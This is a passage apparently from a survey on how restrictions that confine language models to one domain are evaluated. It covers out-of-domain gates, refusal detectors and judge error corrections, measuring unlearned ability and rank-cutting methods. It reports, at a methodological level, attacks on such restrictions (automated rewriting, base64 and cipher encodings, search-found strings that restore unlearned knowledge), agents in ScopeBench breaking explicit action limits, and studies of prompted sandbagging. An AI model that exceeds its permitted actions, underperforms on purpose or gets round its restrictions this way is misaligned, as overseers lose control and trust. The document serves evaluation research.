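The far tests may also be easier than they look. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues noticed that the discussion posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. When they used a model's raw probability for a text as the score, AUROC on SST-2 was 0.008, which they attribute to language models giving short texts higher probability. The score therefore put the two kinds of text in the wrong order almost every time, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.992. A gate that measured little more than length could thus be nearly perfect on this test. Among the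 far tests, Shaheen and Mendelson's gate did worst on IMDB, where the outside texts are whole reviews and length probably helps less.

Results can also vary widely between out-of-domain test sets for the same intended domain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied the likelihood ratio to questions given to a model specialized in mathematics. AUROC was 0.97 against one set of everyday questions but 0.13 against another, which is far worse than guessing. Scoring the model's answer given the question raised the lower figure to 0.75.

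Some of the gate's apparent errors on AG News are labeling problems. The dataset files an article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss under science and technology, and the gate passed it when business news was the intended domain. When science and technology was the intended domain, the gate passed a business article about Microsoft's messaging software. Shaheen and Mendelson conclude that many of the errors reflect an overlap between the sections. But they looked only at the outside articles that the gate scored as most normal, so we can't tell from their examples what share of all the errors the overlap explains.

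On CLINC150, the gate blocked 83% of intended requests. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for 150 narrow intents. Many intents activate the same general features, so the transitions the gate learns as normal also cover many outside requests. The larger Gemma model did better, with an AUROC of 0.836 and 48% of intended requests blocked, which fits this explanation. But the likelihood ratio doesn't use these features and also did badly on CLINC150, so coarse features can't fully explain the poor results. Another reason may be that the intended domain is so broad, from banking to cooking, that few requests look unusual compared with it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that an older method that also learns which intent each training request belongs to reached an AUROC of 0.982 on CLINC150, while their likelihood ratio reached at most 0.917. The outside requests can therefore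 be separated from the intended ones, at least by a method that treats the domain as 150 small ones.

### How many requests are enough

Even a perfect result on a well-chosen set leaves some doubt. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the outside requests of some kind. The probability that it answers none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

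*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Yunis and colleagues use 256 prompts for each category in most of their tests. If the model answers none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such requests it would answer is about 1.2%, so a bot that receives 100,000 of these requests could still answer 1,200. In one test, a second language model repeatedly rewrites each request to get past the restriction. They use only 10 prompts per dataset for this test because it is their most resource-intensive. If the model answers none of those 10, the limit is about 26%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 prompts with no answers.

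The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts from one dataset usually are not. They often share a template, a source and a style, so if the model refuses one, it will probably refuse the rest. If refusal depended only on the template, 256 prompts with the same template would amount to a single observation.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated results. If *n* prompts come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the prompts provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 256 prompts drawn equally from four datasets, with a modest correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about 35 independent prompts, and the upper limit after a perfect result rises from 1.2% to about 8%. Four datasets is a realistic number, since Yunis and colleagues' summarization category draws on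 four, text completion on three, and the general instructions on one.

More prompts from the same datasets would help little compared with prompts from new sources. With four datasets and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same dataset, even an unlimited number of prompts would be only about as informative as 40 independent ones. When Larson and colleagues wrote CLINC150, they took at most four outside requests from each task prompt they gave to crowd workers. They also put all the requests from one task prompt in either the training data or the test data, so that near-copies of training examples could not inflate the score.

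## How is a refusal told apart from a broken reply or an answer?

A refusal rate depends on how a person or program sorts the replies. Suppose a user asks for a chili recipe from a bot built to judge film reviews. The bot might decline, or decline and then give the recipe anyway. It might list the ingredients without the steps, print the same word forty times, give a recipe that doesn't work, or give one that does. Which of these replies count as success depends on the purpose of the restriction.

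| Reply to an outside request | Goal: serve customers well | Goal: withhold outside help | Goal: show that the ability is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | success | success | no evidence either way |
| Refusal followed by an answer | failure | failure | failure if the answer is right |
| Partial answer | failure | failure if the part is useful | some ability remains |
| Wrong answer | failure | success if the user can't use it | weak evidence of loss |
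| Gibberish | failure | success | weak evidence of loss |
| Correct answer | failure | failure | failure |

A shop needs its model to refuse clearly, because a customer who gets gibberish may think the whole service is down. A test of whether the model has lost an ability needs to measure its accuracy on tasks outside the intended domain instead.

Published evaluations classify replies differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort replies into full, partial and no compliance by what the model delivered, regardless of what it said it would do, so a refusal followed by the full recipe counts as full compliance. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, use only two classes. A reply is "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. Every other reply, including nonsense,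 counts as a refusal.

Borderline replies need written rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague deflection with no content as a refusal, and a request for missing information as ambiguous. The second rule would not suit every restricted bot. If a customer asks Pepper for Python code and Pepper asks which version, it has already agreed to help.

These classification choices can change the results a lot. In Bin Safi's *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), some models, when asked how to steal card data, explained how to protect it instead. Counting such replies as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Evaluators should set the classification rules before seeing any model's results.

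### Word lists

The simplest detector looks for typical refusal words. Yunis and colleagues search the first 30 characters of each reply for any of nine strings, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "won't". They ignore the rest of the reply because those words can appear in a legitimate answer, and because they never saw a model start answering and then refuse. They thought a model might refuse and then answer, and their detector counts such a reply as a refusal.

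They also tried language models as judges. Running a leading commercial model on every reply would have cost too much. The largest judge they ran themselves, Llama 3 70B, missed many more refusals than the word list did and misclassified many more answers as refusals.

This result probably depends heavily on their set-up. Their system prompt and training taught the models to refuse with one fixed sentence, "I cannot answer that", which a word list can easily detect. Xie and colleagues tested replies from many models that refused in their own words. On these replies, the same Llama model agreed with human labels far better than a word list did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.37. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

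Three smaller comparisons in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also favor trained classifiers over word lists.

| Source | Replies with human labels | Word list: agreement | Word list: κ | Classifier: agreement | Classifier: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 | – | 0.37 | – | 0.81 |
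| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 401 | 90.0% | 0.80 | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 77.5% | 0.54 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 50 | 68% | – | 86% | – |

The word lists' errors were mostly missed refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the list missed 41 of 94 refusals, usually because the model declined indirectly. "I can only help with film reviews" is clearly a refusal but contains none of Yunis and colleagues' nine strings. Missed refusals make a restriction look weaker than it is on outside requests and better than it is on intended ones, where the evaluator overlooks customers the bot turned away. Word lists can also make the opposite error, such as counting a news summary that begins "Shops cannot open on Sundays" as a refusal.

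*Measuring What Matters* (2025) suggests fitting the word list to the phrases a particular application uses. It also warns that ready-made refusal classifiers may miss an application's own way of refusing because they are trained on generic data.

### When gibberish counts as a refusal

A word list fails completely on some restricted models. Circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's activations on requests outside its domain, often leave the model unable to produce sentences. In an example from Yunis and colleagues, a model restricted to sentiment analysis was asked to write a letter to its younger self and replied with "words words TV" and then "TV" over and over.

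For these models they added a second rule, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a repeated pattern of four or more strings. They tuned the rule on 90 replies, 30 each to intended requests, seen outside requests and unseen outside requests. It made one error, missing a broken reply made of punctuation marks that did not repeat. But a rule usually does well on the replies used to tune it. Even if it made no errors on 30 fresh replies to intended requests, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

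As a result, a bot that politely declines every outside request and a bot that answers each one with "TV" both get a refusal rate of 100%. This is fair if the goal is only to withhold help, but it hides a serious difference for a shop, so the evaluator should report gibberish and refusals separately. The operator could also run the repetition check in the live product and replace any broken reply with a standard refusal.

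*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the method, also counted broken text as refusal. It used refusal words together with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. It applied this rule to harmless requests that the model should have answered, where counting gibberish as refusal makes the method look worse, whereas the same rule makes the method look better on requests outside the intended domain.

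Gibberish can also come from a request the model did not understand. Yunis and colleagues tried to get past their own restrictions by writing requests in base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits. Most of the replies were invalid base64 or generic phrases such as "Hello world!", so the models had given no real help, even though the attack appeared to beat every method.

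Xie and colleagues got the opposite result from similar behavior. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fulfilled 67% of their unsafe requests in plain English but none when the requests were written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. Most models they tested could not read the ciphers and often replied with nonsense, which they counted as refusal. So when a model fails to understand encoded requests, one evaluation can score the restriction as failing completely and another can score it as fully successful.

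*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a similar defect, in which a judge scored replies that merely echoed the request as refusals. Most of the defects it lists made models look safer than they were. It adds that nobody looks for a bug when the results show no successful attacks.

### How well judges agree with people

Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels to test which automatic judges can be trusted. In 2024, GPT-4o with a plain prompt agreed with the human labels at a κ of 0.79. Fine-tuning on 2,640 of the labels raised models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to about 0.81, and they ran in a small fraction of the time. Asking a judge to reason step by step often lowered agreement. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell to −0.51 because it reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a verdict.

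A strong current model does better on ordinary replies. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 100 replies to harmful requests as full, partial or no compliance, and its labels matched human labels on 95 of them (κ = 0.86).

A judge can have high overall agreement with a reference and still be useless. Bin Safi had eight models classify the same replies to jailbreak prompts as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. On one set of 900, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78% of the time. But it never used the label "comply", which the reference judge had given to 128 replies. It labeled most of those "evasive". A judge that answered "refuse" every time would have agreed on about 72% of the set, because refusals were so common. Bin Safi's simple remedy is to print how many replies the judge put in each class. If the count for "comply" is zero,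 someone should read the replies.

The reference judge's labels can't be treated as ground truth either. In a smaller sample from the same set, human annotators' labels implied a compliance rate of 28%, while the reference judge's labels on the same replies implied 15%.

People disagree as well, especially about partial help. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement was 97% for refusals but 49% for partial refusals. The 96.3% figure in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* excludes 49 of the 450 replies, those on which its three annotators disagreed. Over all 450, the classifier matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered some help.

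The classifier in that comparison, WildGuard, is also easy to mislead when a reply both refuses and answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" in front of 282 otherwise unchanged harmful replies. For 52% of the replies, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal. WildGuard's training data help explain this result, because all 10,651 refusals among the replies to harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful", which did little to teach the classifier to check the text after a refusal.

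Attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. But an attack that generates thousands of replies and keeps whichever the judge flags will also select for the judge's mistakes. Yunis and colleagues' rewriting attack has a similar weakness. It uses their own refusal detector to decide whether an attempt has succeeded, so it may stop at a reply that lacks the usual refusal words but doesn't answer the request.

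Most of these judges were built for harmful requests, but most requests outside an allowlist are harmless, so a judge that only checks for harm will count a chili recipe from the film-review bot as acceptable. For scoping, evaluators need to specify the intended domain in the judge's prompt and have it classify whether the reply did any of the outside task. They also need to check the judge's accuracy on that classification separately.

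### Correcting for detector error

If an evaluator knows how often a detector errs, simple algebra can correct the refusal rate. Let *t* be the true refusal rate and *o* the rate the detector reports. The detector's sensitivity *s* is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity *c* is the share of all other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The reported refusals consist of the real ones it caught and the other replies it mislabeled:

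*o* = *ts* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*).

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *o* = *t*(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*), and so

*t* = (*o* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It requires a detector that is better than chance, meaning *s* + *c* is greater than 1.

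Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and labels 80% of a model's replies to out-of-domain requests as refusals. The true refusal rate is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%. In 1,000 replies, that means about 824 real refusals, of which the detector correctly labeled 782. It also mislabeled 18 of the other 176 replies as refusals, for a total of 800.

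The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but they don't cancel on intended requests. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of those, the same detector will flag almost 12% as refusals (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10), and most of these will be false alarms. An evaluator who wants to measure how often customers are wrongly turned away therefore needs a detector with very high specificity.

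The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *c* from replies that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. With *n* test replies, *m*₁ hand-labeled refusals and *m*₀ hand-labeled replies of other kinds, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

With 256 test replies and 100 hand-labeled replies of each kind, the 95% interval around 82% runs from about 75% to 90%. The two-point correction is much smaller than this uncertainty.

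The formula also assumes that the detector errs as often on the test replies as on the hand-labeled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly when an evaluator compares models. When one judge marked biology answers from two models, *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for the other's. In Fiedler's case study, applying one shared correction to both models could reverse their ranking.

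Restriction methods could produce even larger differences, since a word list matches nearly every "I cannot answer that" and almost no gibberish. Labeling a sample of replies from each restricted model, separately for requests inside and outside the intended domain, would be safest.

### Agents that act

An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to run commands or send requests to a website. Its final message may be poor evidence of whether it stayed within its limits, because it could break a rule, notice, and then decline to finish the task.

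*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 30 computer-security tasks that restrict the agent's actions rather than its topics. In one task, the agent has an ordinary account on a company's helpdesk and must check whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The ticket contains a secret code that the agent can get only by reassigning the ticket, and its instructions forbid reassigning any ticket. An agent that tries to read the ticket, fails and stops has done the task correctly.

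Every task has this form, so an agent that submits the code has certainly broken the rules. Eight models made 1,440 runs under such limits, and the agent submitted the code in 227 of them. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then read the full record of actions in the other 1,213 runs and found violations in 331 more. In 46 of those, the code appeared in a tool's output, but the agent never submitted it. In the other 285, the agent broke the rules without getting the code. Together the two checks found violations in 558 runs, or 39%.

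The judge tended to flag too much. An expert reviewed 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had not, and found real violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the others. From this audit, Caldwell and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. They then apply the correction only to the runs that needed a judge. If *m* is the share of runs with a proven violation and *q* is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged, the violation rate is

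*m* + (1 − *m*)(*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

For Claude Opus 4.8, *m* was 9.4% and *q* was 22.7%. The correction lowers its violation rate from 30% to about 23%. Across all eight models together, it lowers the rate from 39% to about 32%.

The estimate of perfect sensitivity is uncertain, because finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, there would be about 50 missed violations among the 882 runs the judge cleared.

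The choice of audit matters even more. On an earlier set of 100 runs labeled by five people, the judge's specificity was only 65.4%, mostly because of runs on which the labelers disagreed. Using that figure in the formula for all eight models would give a negative rate of hidden violations, which rounds up to zero. Zero can't be right, because the code appeared in 46 runs, and those are violations regardless of the judge's verdict.

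Caldwell and colleagues also ran every task without restrictions to see what each model could do. Trinity Large Thinking followed the rules most often, in 87% of its runs, but it completed only 12% of the tasks when run without restrictions. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the rules in 70% of its runs and completed 81% of the tasks without restrictions, which is better evidence of restraint.

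## How is lost ability outside the domain measured?

To find out what a restriction has removed, an evaluator has to get the model to attempt tasks outside the intended domain and score its answers. Most studies use multiple-choice exams because the model has to pick an option and a program can score the choice.

### Correcting for guesses

A raw score includes lucky guesses, so it makes a restriction look weaker than it is. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting chance from both scores:

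remaining ability = (restricted score − chance) / (original score − chance).

Suppose a restriction lowers a model's chemistry score from 65% to 35%. The remaining ability is (35 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 10/40, or a quarter. Dividing the raw scores, 35 by 65, would suggest the model kept more than half.

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to some share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so *k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. In the example, *k* falls from 53% to 13%, which is again a quarter of the original. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses *k* as its corrected score. This measures how much of the exam the restricted model knows, but measuring how much the restriction removed also requires the original model's *k*.

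Real models also have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options scores 50%, and so does one that can answer a third of the questions outright and guesses the rest. The formula gives both the same result, although only the second could answer any of the questions without seeing the options.

### When scores reach the floor

The correction is unreliable if the original model scored close to chance. On an exam of 1,200 questions, about the size of WMDP-Bio, a model that guesses will score within 2.5 points of chance in 95% of attempts. If the original model scored 65%, 2.5 points is about 6% of its margin above chance. If it scored 33%, like the weaker of Delcourt and colleagues' two models on science and technology, 2.5 points is almost a third of that margin. With only 200 questions, the variation from luck could be as large as three-quarters of the weaker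 model's margin.

This floor effect also hides differences between restrictions. Someone who has forgotten the last year of a chemistry degree and someone who never studied chemistry could both score 25% on a hard enough exam. Adding easier questions helps tell them apart.

Evaluators can also measure how well the model predicts text about the subject. Its average prediction error, called the loss, can keep rising after exam scores have reached their floor at chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) converts this loss into a ratio of computation. The researchers train ordinary models with various amounts of computation and record each one's loss. They then estimate how much computation an ordinary model would need to match the restricted model's loss, and divide that by the amount the restricted model actually used.

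*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar comparison as a penalty. Two models trained on data filtered to remove biology had penalties of 95% and 96%, meaning they predicted biology text about as well as ordinary models trained with a twentieth of the computation or less. A third model was trained with a method that gathers biology knowledge in particular weights, which the developer then deletes. It had a penalty of 99%, equivalent to a hundredth of the computation. An exam might not show these differences, because all three models could score 25%.

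On the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environment, the penalties were 7% for the weaker filter, 67% for the stricter one and 38% for the deletion method. These penalties are side effects if the developer wants to block only biology, but part of the goal if the intended domain is, for example, history. The main drawback of this measure is that it requires training a series of ordinary models for comparison. A model that predicts chemistry text well also may not be able to solve chemistry problems.

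### Scores below chance

A model that guesses on 1,200 four-option questions would get about 300 right, and would get fewer than 276 only about one time in 20. A model that gets only 150 right is probably avoiding the correct answers, which requires some ability to recognize them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this reasoning from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect faked impairments. But a model with false beliefs about a subject could also score below chance, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible.

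The formula gives a negative number in such cases, for example −25% for a fall from 65% to 15%. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* sets negative values to zero, which discards a useful warning.

A score at chance doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small models told to underperform, and they tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that none of the 12 combinations tested in the pilot scored significantly below chance.

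### Favorite letters and revealing options

A model that always answers "A" on a four-option test scores 25% if A is right a quarter of the time, but 40% if A is right 40% of the time. Estimating a model's preference for each letter and dividing it out only partly helps. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that this made answers less skewed toward the model's preferred letters but hardly changed how often they flipped when the options were reordered.

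*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's accuracy on four-option questions reflects more than a preference for certain answer positions. If a model ignores what the options say and picks position *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, its accuracy on questions whose right answer is in position *j* is also *q*ⱼ. The four probabilities add up to 100%, so the four accuracies must too. Accuracies of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% are therefore no evidence of knowledge, even though the model would score 55% overall if three-quarters of the right answers were in the first position. Accuracies of 60%, 30%, 25% and 25% add up to 140%, so the model must be using the content of the options. Dividing that total by four gives 35%, the model's score when the right answers are spread equally across the positions.

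A stricter test presents each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. A model that always picks the same position is right in exactly 6 of those orders. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) uses 6 as the most correct answers a fully unlearned model should give per question. It also counts only questions that the original model got right in every order, which removes lucky guesses from the baseline.

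The order of answer options can also inflate the baseline. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared models that had learned a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with models retrained without those questions. In one test, the gap in accuracy was 18 points with the options in their original order but only 5 points after the researchers rotated them, so much of the apparent knowledge was tied to that order.

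Reordering the options doesn't help if a model can pick the right one without seeing the question. Some models beat chance on multiple-choice exams with the questions removed, so EleutherAI made a version of WMDP-Bio that leaves out the questions most open to such shortcuts and keeps 868. For an exam with this flaw, "chance" in the formula should be the score a model can get from the options alone. If that score is 35%, the model that fell from 65% to 35% has lost all the ability the exam can measure, not three-quarters of it.

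### When multiple-choice and free answers disagree

If the evaluator removes the options from multiple-choice questions and marks written answers instead, guessing adds almost nothing to the score. But a model that can no longer write a sentence also scores zero, even if it retains the knowledge being tested.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* used multiple-choice questions and written answers to test 12 methods for making an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 forget hazardous biology. One method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to make its original text on the subject less likely. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on the subject toward a random direction. The two methods scored 28% and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. For written answers, a separate model judged whether each reply implied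 the correct answer. The original model's replies did so on 70% of the questions, compared with 16% for the RMU model and 2% for the NPO model.

If the original model also scored about 70% on multiple choice, as Che and colleagues found for a Llama 3 model, then RMU left about 4% of the ability as measured by the multiple-choice test and 23% as measured by the written one. Only the written test shows that a fair amount of usable knowledge remained.

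The NPO model's 2% is harder to interpret. When asked in writing about a risk of obtaining virus particles, it output "@nate" repeatedly. It also gave all four option letters similarly low scores, which suggests that the training had suppressed every option rather than changed which one it treated as correct. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. An NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. Without that option, the NPO model would have had to choose among answers it otherwise avoided.

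Results from the two formats can also differ in the other direction. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) warns that training can teach a model to give made-up answers while leaving the original knowledge in place. Such a model fails open questions but can still choose the right answer to multiple-choice questions.

Even a single multiple-choice question can be marked in several ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare three of them:

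- take the letter, from A to D, that the model considers most probable;
- take the option whose full text has the highest average log-probability per token;
- let the model write a reply and check it against the right answer.

In one test, researchers added a string of text, found by a search program, to try to bring back knowledge that a model was supposed to have unlearned. The model then scored 53.9% when marked by letter, which was close to the original model's score, but 26.3% when marked by written reply, which meant the attack had achieved almost nothing. The researchers recommend reporting results in every format. If there is room for only one, it should be the format that users will meet, which for a chatbot is usually a written reply.

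### Non-transferable learning

Scoring a restriction by how far it lowers accuracy outside the domain goes back to work on image classifiers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to protect the owners of expensive models by making a classifier accurate on one kind of image and useless on others. They trained it to minimize

*L* = *L*ᵢₙ − min(β, α · *L*ₒᵤₜ · *D*).

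*L*ᵢₙ is the classifier's error on intended images, and *L*ₒᵤₜ is its error on outside images. Minimizing *L* keeps the classifier accurate on intended images and, because of the minus sign, pushes up its error on outside images. The constant α sets the strength of that push, and β caps it so that training doesn't reduce accuracy on intended images just to make the classifier even worse on outside ones.

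*D* measures how differently the network represents intended and outside images internally. Without it, training might change only the last layer, which someone with a few labeled outside images could easily repair. Wang and colleagues calculate *D* by comparing pairs of images. The similarity of two images with internal representations *z* and *z*′ is e^(−‖*z* − *z*′‖²), which is 1 when the representations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. *D* is proportional to the average similarity within the intended images, plus the average within the outside images, minus twice the average between the two groups. It is zero when the groups have the same distribution, and it is capped.

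Non-transferable learning was tested on five collections of digits. For example, an ordinary classifier trained on MNIST-M, which shows handwritten digits against varied backgrounds, correctly classified 91.3% of those digits and 97.0% of the plain handwritten digits in MNIST. After non-transferable learning with MNIST as the outside domain, accuracy was 89.2% on MNIST-M and 11.7% on MNIST. Random guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so the classifier kept (11.7 − 10) / (97.0 − 10), or about 2%, of its above-chance accuracy on MNIST.

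Wang and colleagues do not correct their reported drops for chance. For the MNIST-M classifier, they report an average drop of about 80% across the other four collections. With the correction, the average drop is about 94%.

In these tests, the developer had images from the domain to block. Wang and colleagues also tried a version for a developer who has only images from the intended domain. In that version, they trained the classifier to fail on imitations generated by a second network. The table shows both versions for a classifier meant to read SYN-D, a collection of computer-generated digits.

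| Test images | Ordinary training | Outside images known | Only intended images known | Ability left, outside known | Ability left, only intended known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN-D (intended) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 96.9% | – | – |
| MNIST (handwritten) | 60.4% | 10.7% | 39.2% | 1% | 58% |
| MNIST-M (varied backgrounds) | 35.0% | 12.5% | 20.7% | 10% | 43% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 37.8% | 8.3% | 11.4% | −6% | 5% |
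| USPS (from envelopes) | 74.6% | 6.8% | 9.5% | −5% | −1% |

With only the intended images, the restriction worked about as well on house numbers and envelopes, but it left more than half of the ability on MNIST, which was the worst case. Accuracy fell below 15% in 16 of the 20 pairs of collections. An average would hide the exceptions, and a developer who doesn't know what the outside images will look like can't tell which exceptions matter.

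The negative figures are small, and uneven numbers of each digit could explain them. But some later methods deliberately train for wrong answers. Hong and colleagues describe one that replaces each label outside the domain with the next one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. A classifier that learned this perfectly would have an accuracy of 0% but could still read every digit, since subtracting one from its answers would recover the right ones.

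Digits are also an easy case. Hong and colleagues ran the 2021 method on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in several visual styles. Accuracy on outside styles fell only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, a larger but similar collection, it fell from 9.9% to 1.4%, but accuracy on the intended style also fell, from 45.6% to 7.6%. Even where the restriction works at first, fine-tuning can undo much of it. All of these classifiers do a single task on images that look different, whereas restricting a language model usually means separating tasks or subjects.

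### Cutting a model's rank

Rauba and colleagues, whose least-privilege objective asks for the least internal computation that will do the job, built a mechanism for this in January 2026. They call it Nested Least-Privilege Networks. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. The mechanism replaces a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, which is the same as a sum of simple pieces, each made from one column of *B* and one row of *A*. The operator chooses how many pieces, *g*, to keep:

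*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*_g*A*_g.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, and here it can be at most *g*. A higher *g* includes every piece in a lower one, so raising it only adds to what the layer can compute. Cutting the rank of an ordinary model this way ruins it, so Rauba and colleagues train the model further, each time at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank.

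Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, scored at least 99% at its full rank of 2,048 on each of three kinds of true-or-false problem: whether brackets balance, whether one string of letters is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given sequence. At rank 128, it scored 96% on length, 87% on brackets and 76% on sequences. If half of the statements are true, chance is 50%, so with a sixteenth of the rank the model kept about 94%, 76% and 52% of its above-chance accuracy, losing more on the harder problems.

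Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size, scored at least 96% on all three at the same rank. The same rank can therefore leave models with very different amounts of ability.

To suppress particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank of one matrix in one block at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters and 24 blocks. They measured the effect of each cut on MMLU questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most cuts had little effect, but a few hurt some subjects much more than others. They then used a search program to combine promising cuts, rewarding low scores on the subjects to suppress and high scores on the rest, with a heavy penalty if any of the rest fell by more than one percentage point. The search found combinations that suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving the other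 subjects.

Five subjects, 24 blocks and three matrices per block make 360 comparisons at each rank, so some cuts will seem to matter by luck. If no cut had any effect, about 18 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance test. Rauba and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each comparison, they take the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the cut had no effect. They sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*th is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and treat the first *k* differences as real. This keeps the expected share of false differences among them to about 5%. With 360 comparisons, a single difference would need a p-value below about 0.00014 to pass on its own.

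The correction applies to the individual cuts but not to the search that followed. A program that tries many combinations and keeps the best will also keep some that scored well by chance, so the final combination needs to be tested on questions not used in the search.

### Gone or only unspoken

A low score could mean that the model no longer works out the answer, or that it works it out and doesn't express it. Rauba and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. They used Pythia-1B and the bracket problems, and measured three things at each rank:

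1. the model's accuracy with a normal prompt;
2. its accuracy with a prompt that told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead;
3. the accuracy of a probe that read the last layer's activations under the poem prompt.

At ranks of 512 and above, the poem prompt cut the model's accuracy to near chance, but the probe did almost as well as the model had with the normal prompt, so the model was still computing whether the brackets balanced. At ranks of 64 and below, all three measures fell sharply, including the probe. Rauba and colleagues conclude that a low rank removes the ability itself.

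The failed probe is good evidence that the model lost the ability to do the bracket task, but only at a very severe setting. At rank 128, the model still scored 87%. A failed probe also shows only that a weighted sum of the last layer's activations doesn't reveal the answer. An earlier layer might still hold it, or a more complex probe might find it. The loss is also reversible, since the operator can raise the rank again. The probe test was not run on chemistry or biology, where the model has to recall facts from training. In the bracket task, it can work out the answer from the prompt.

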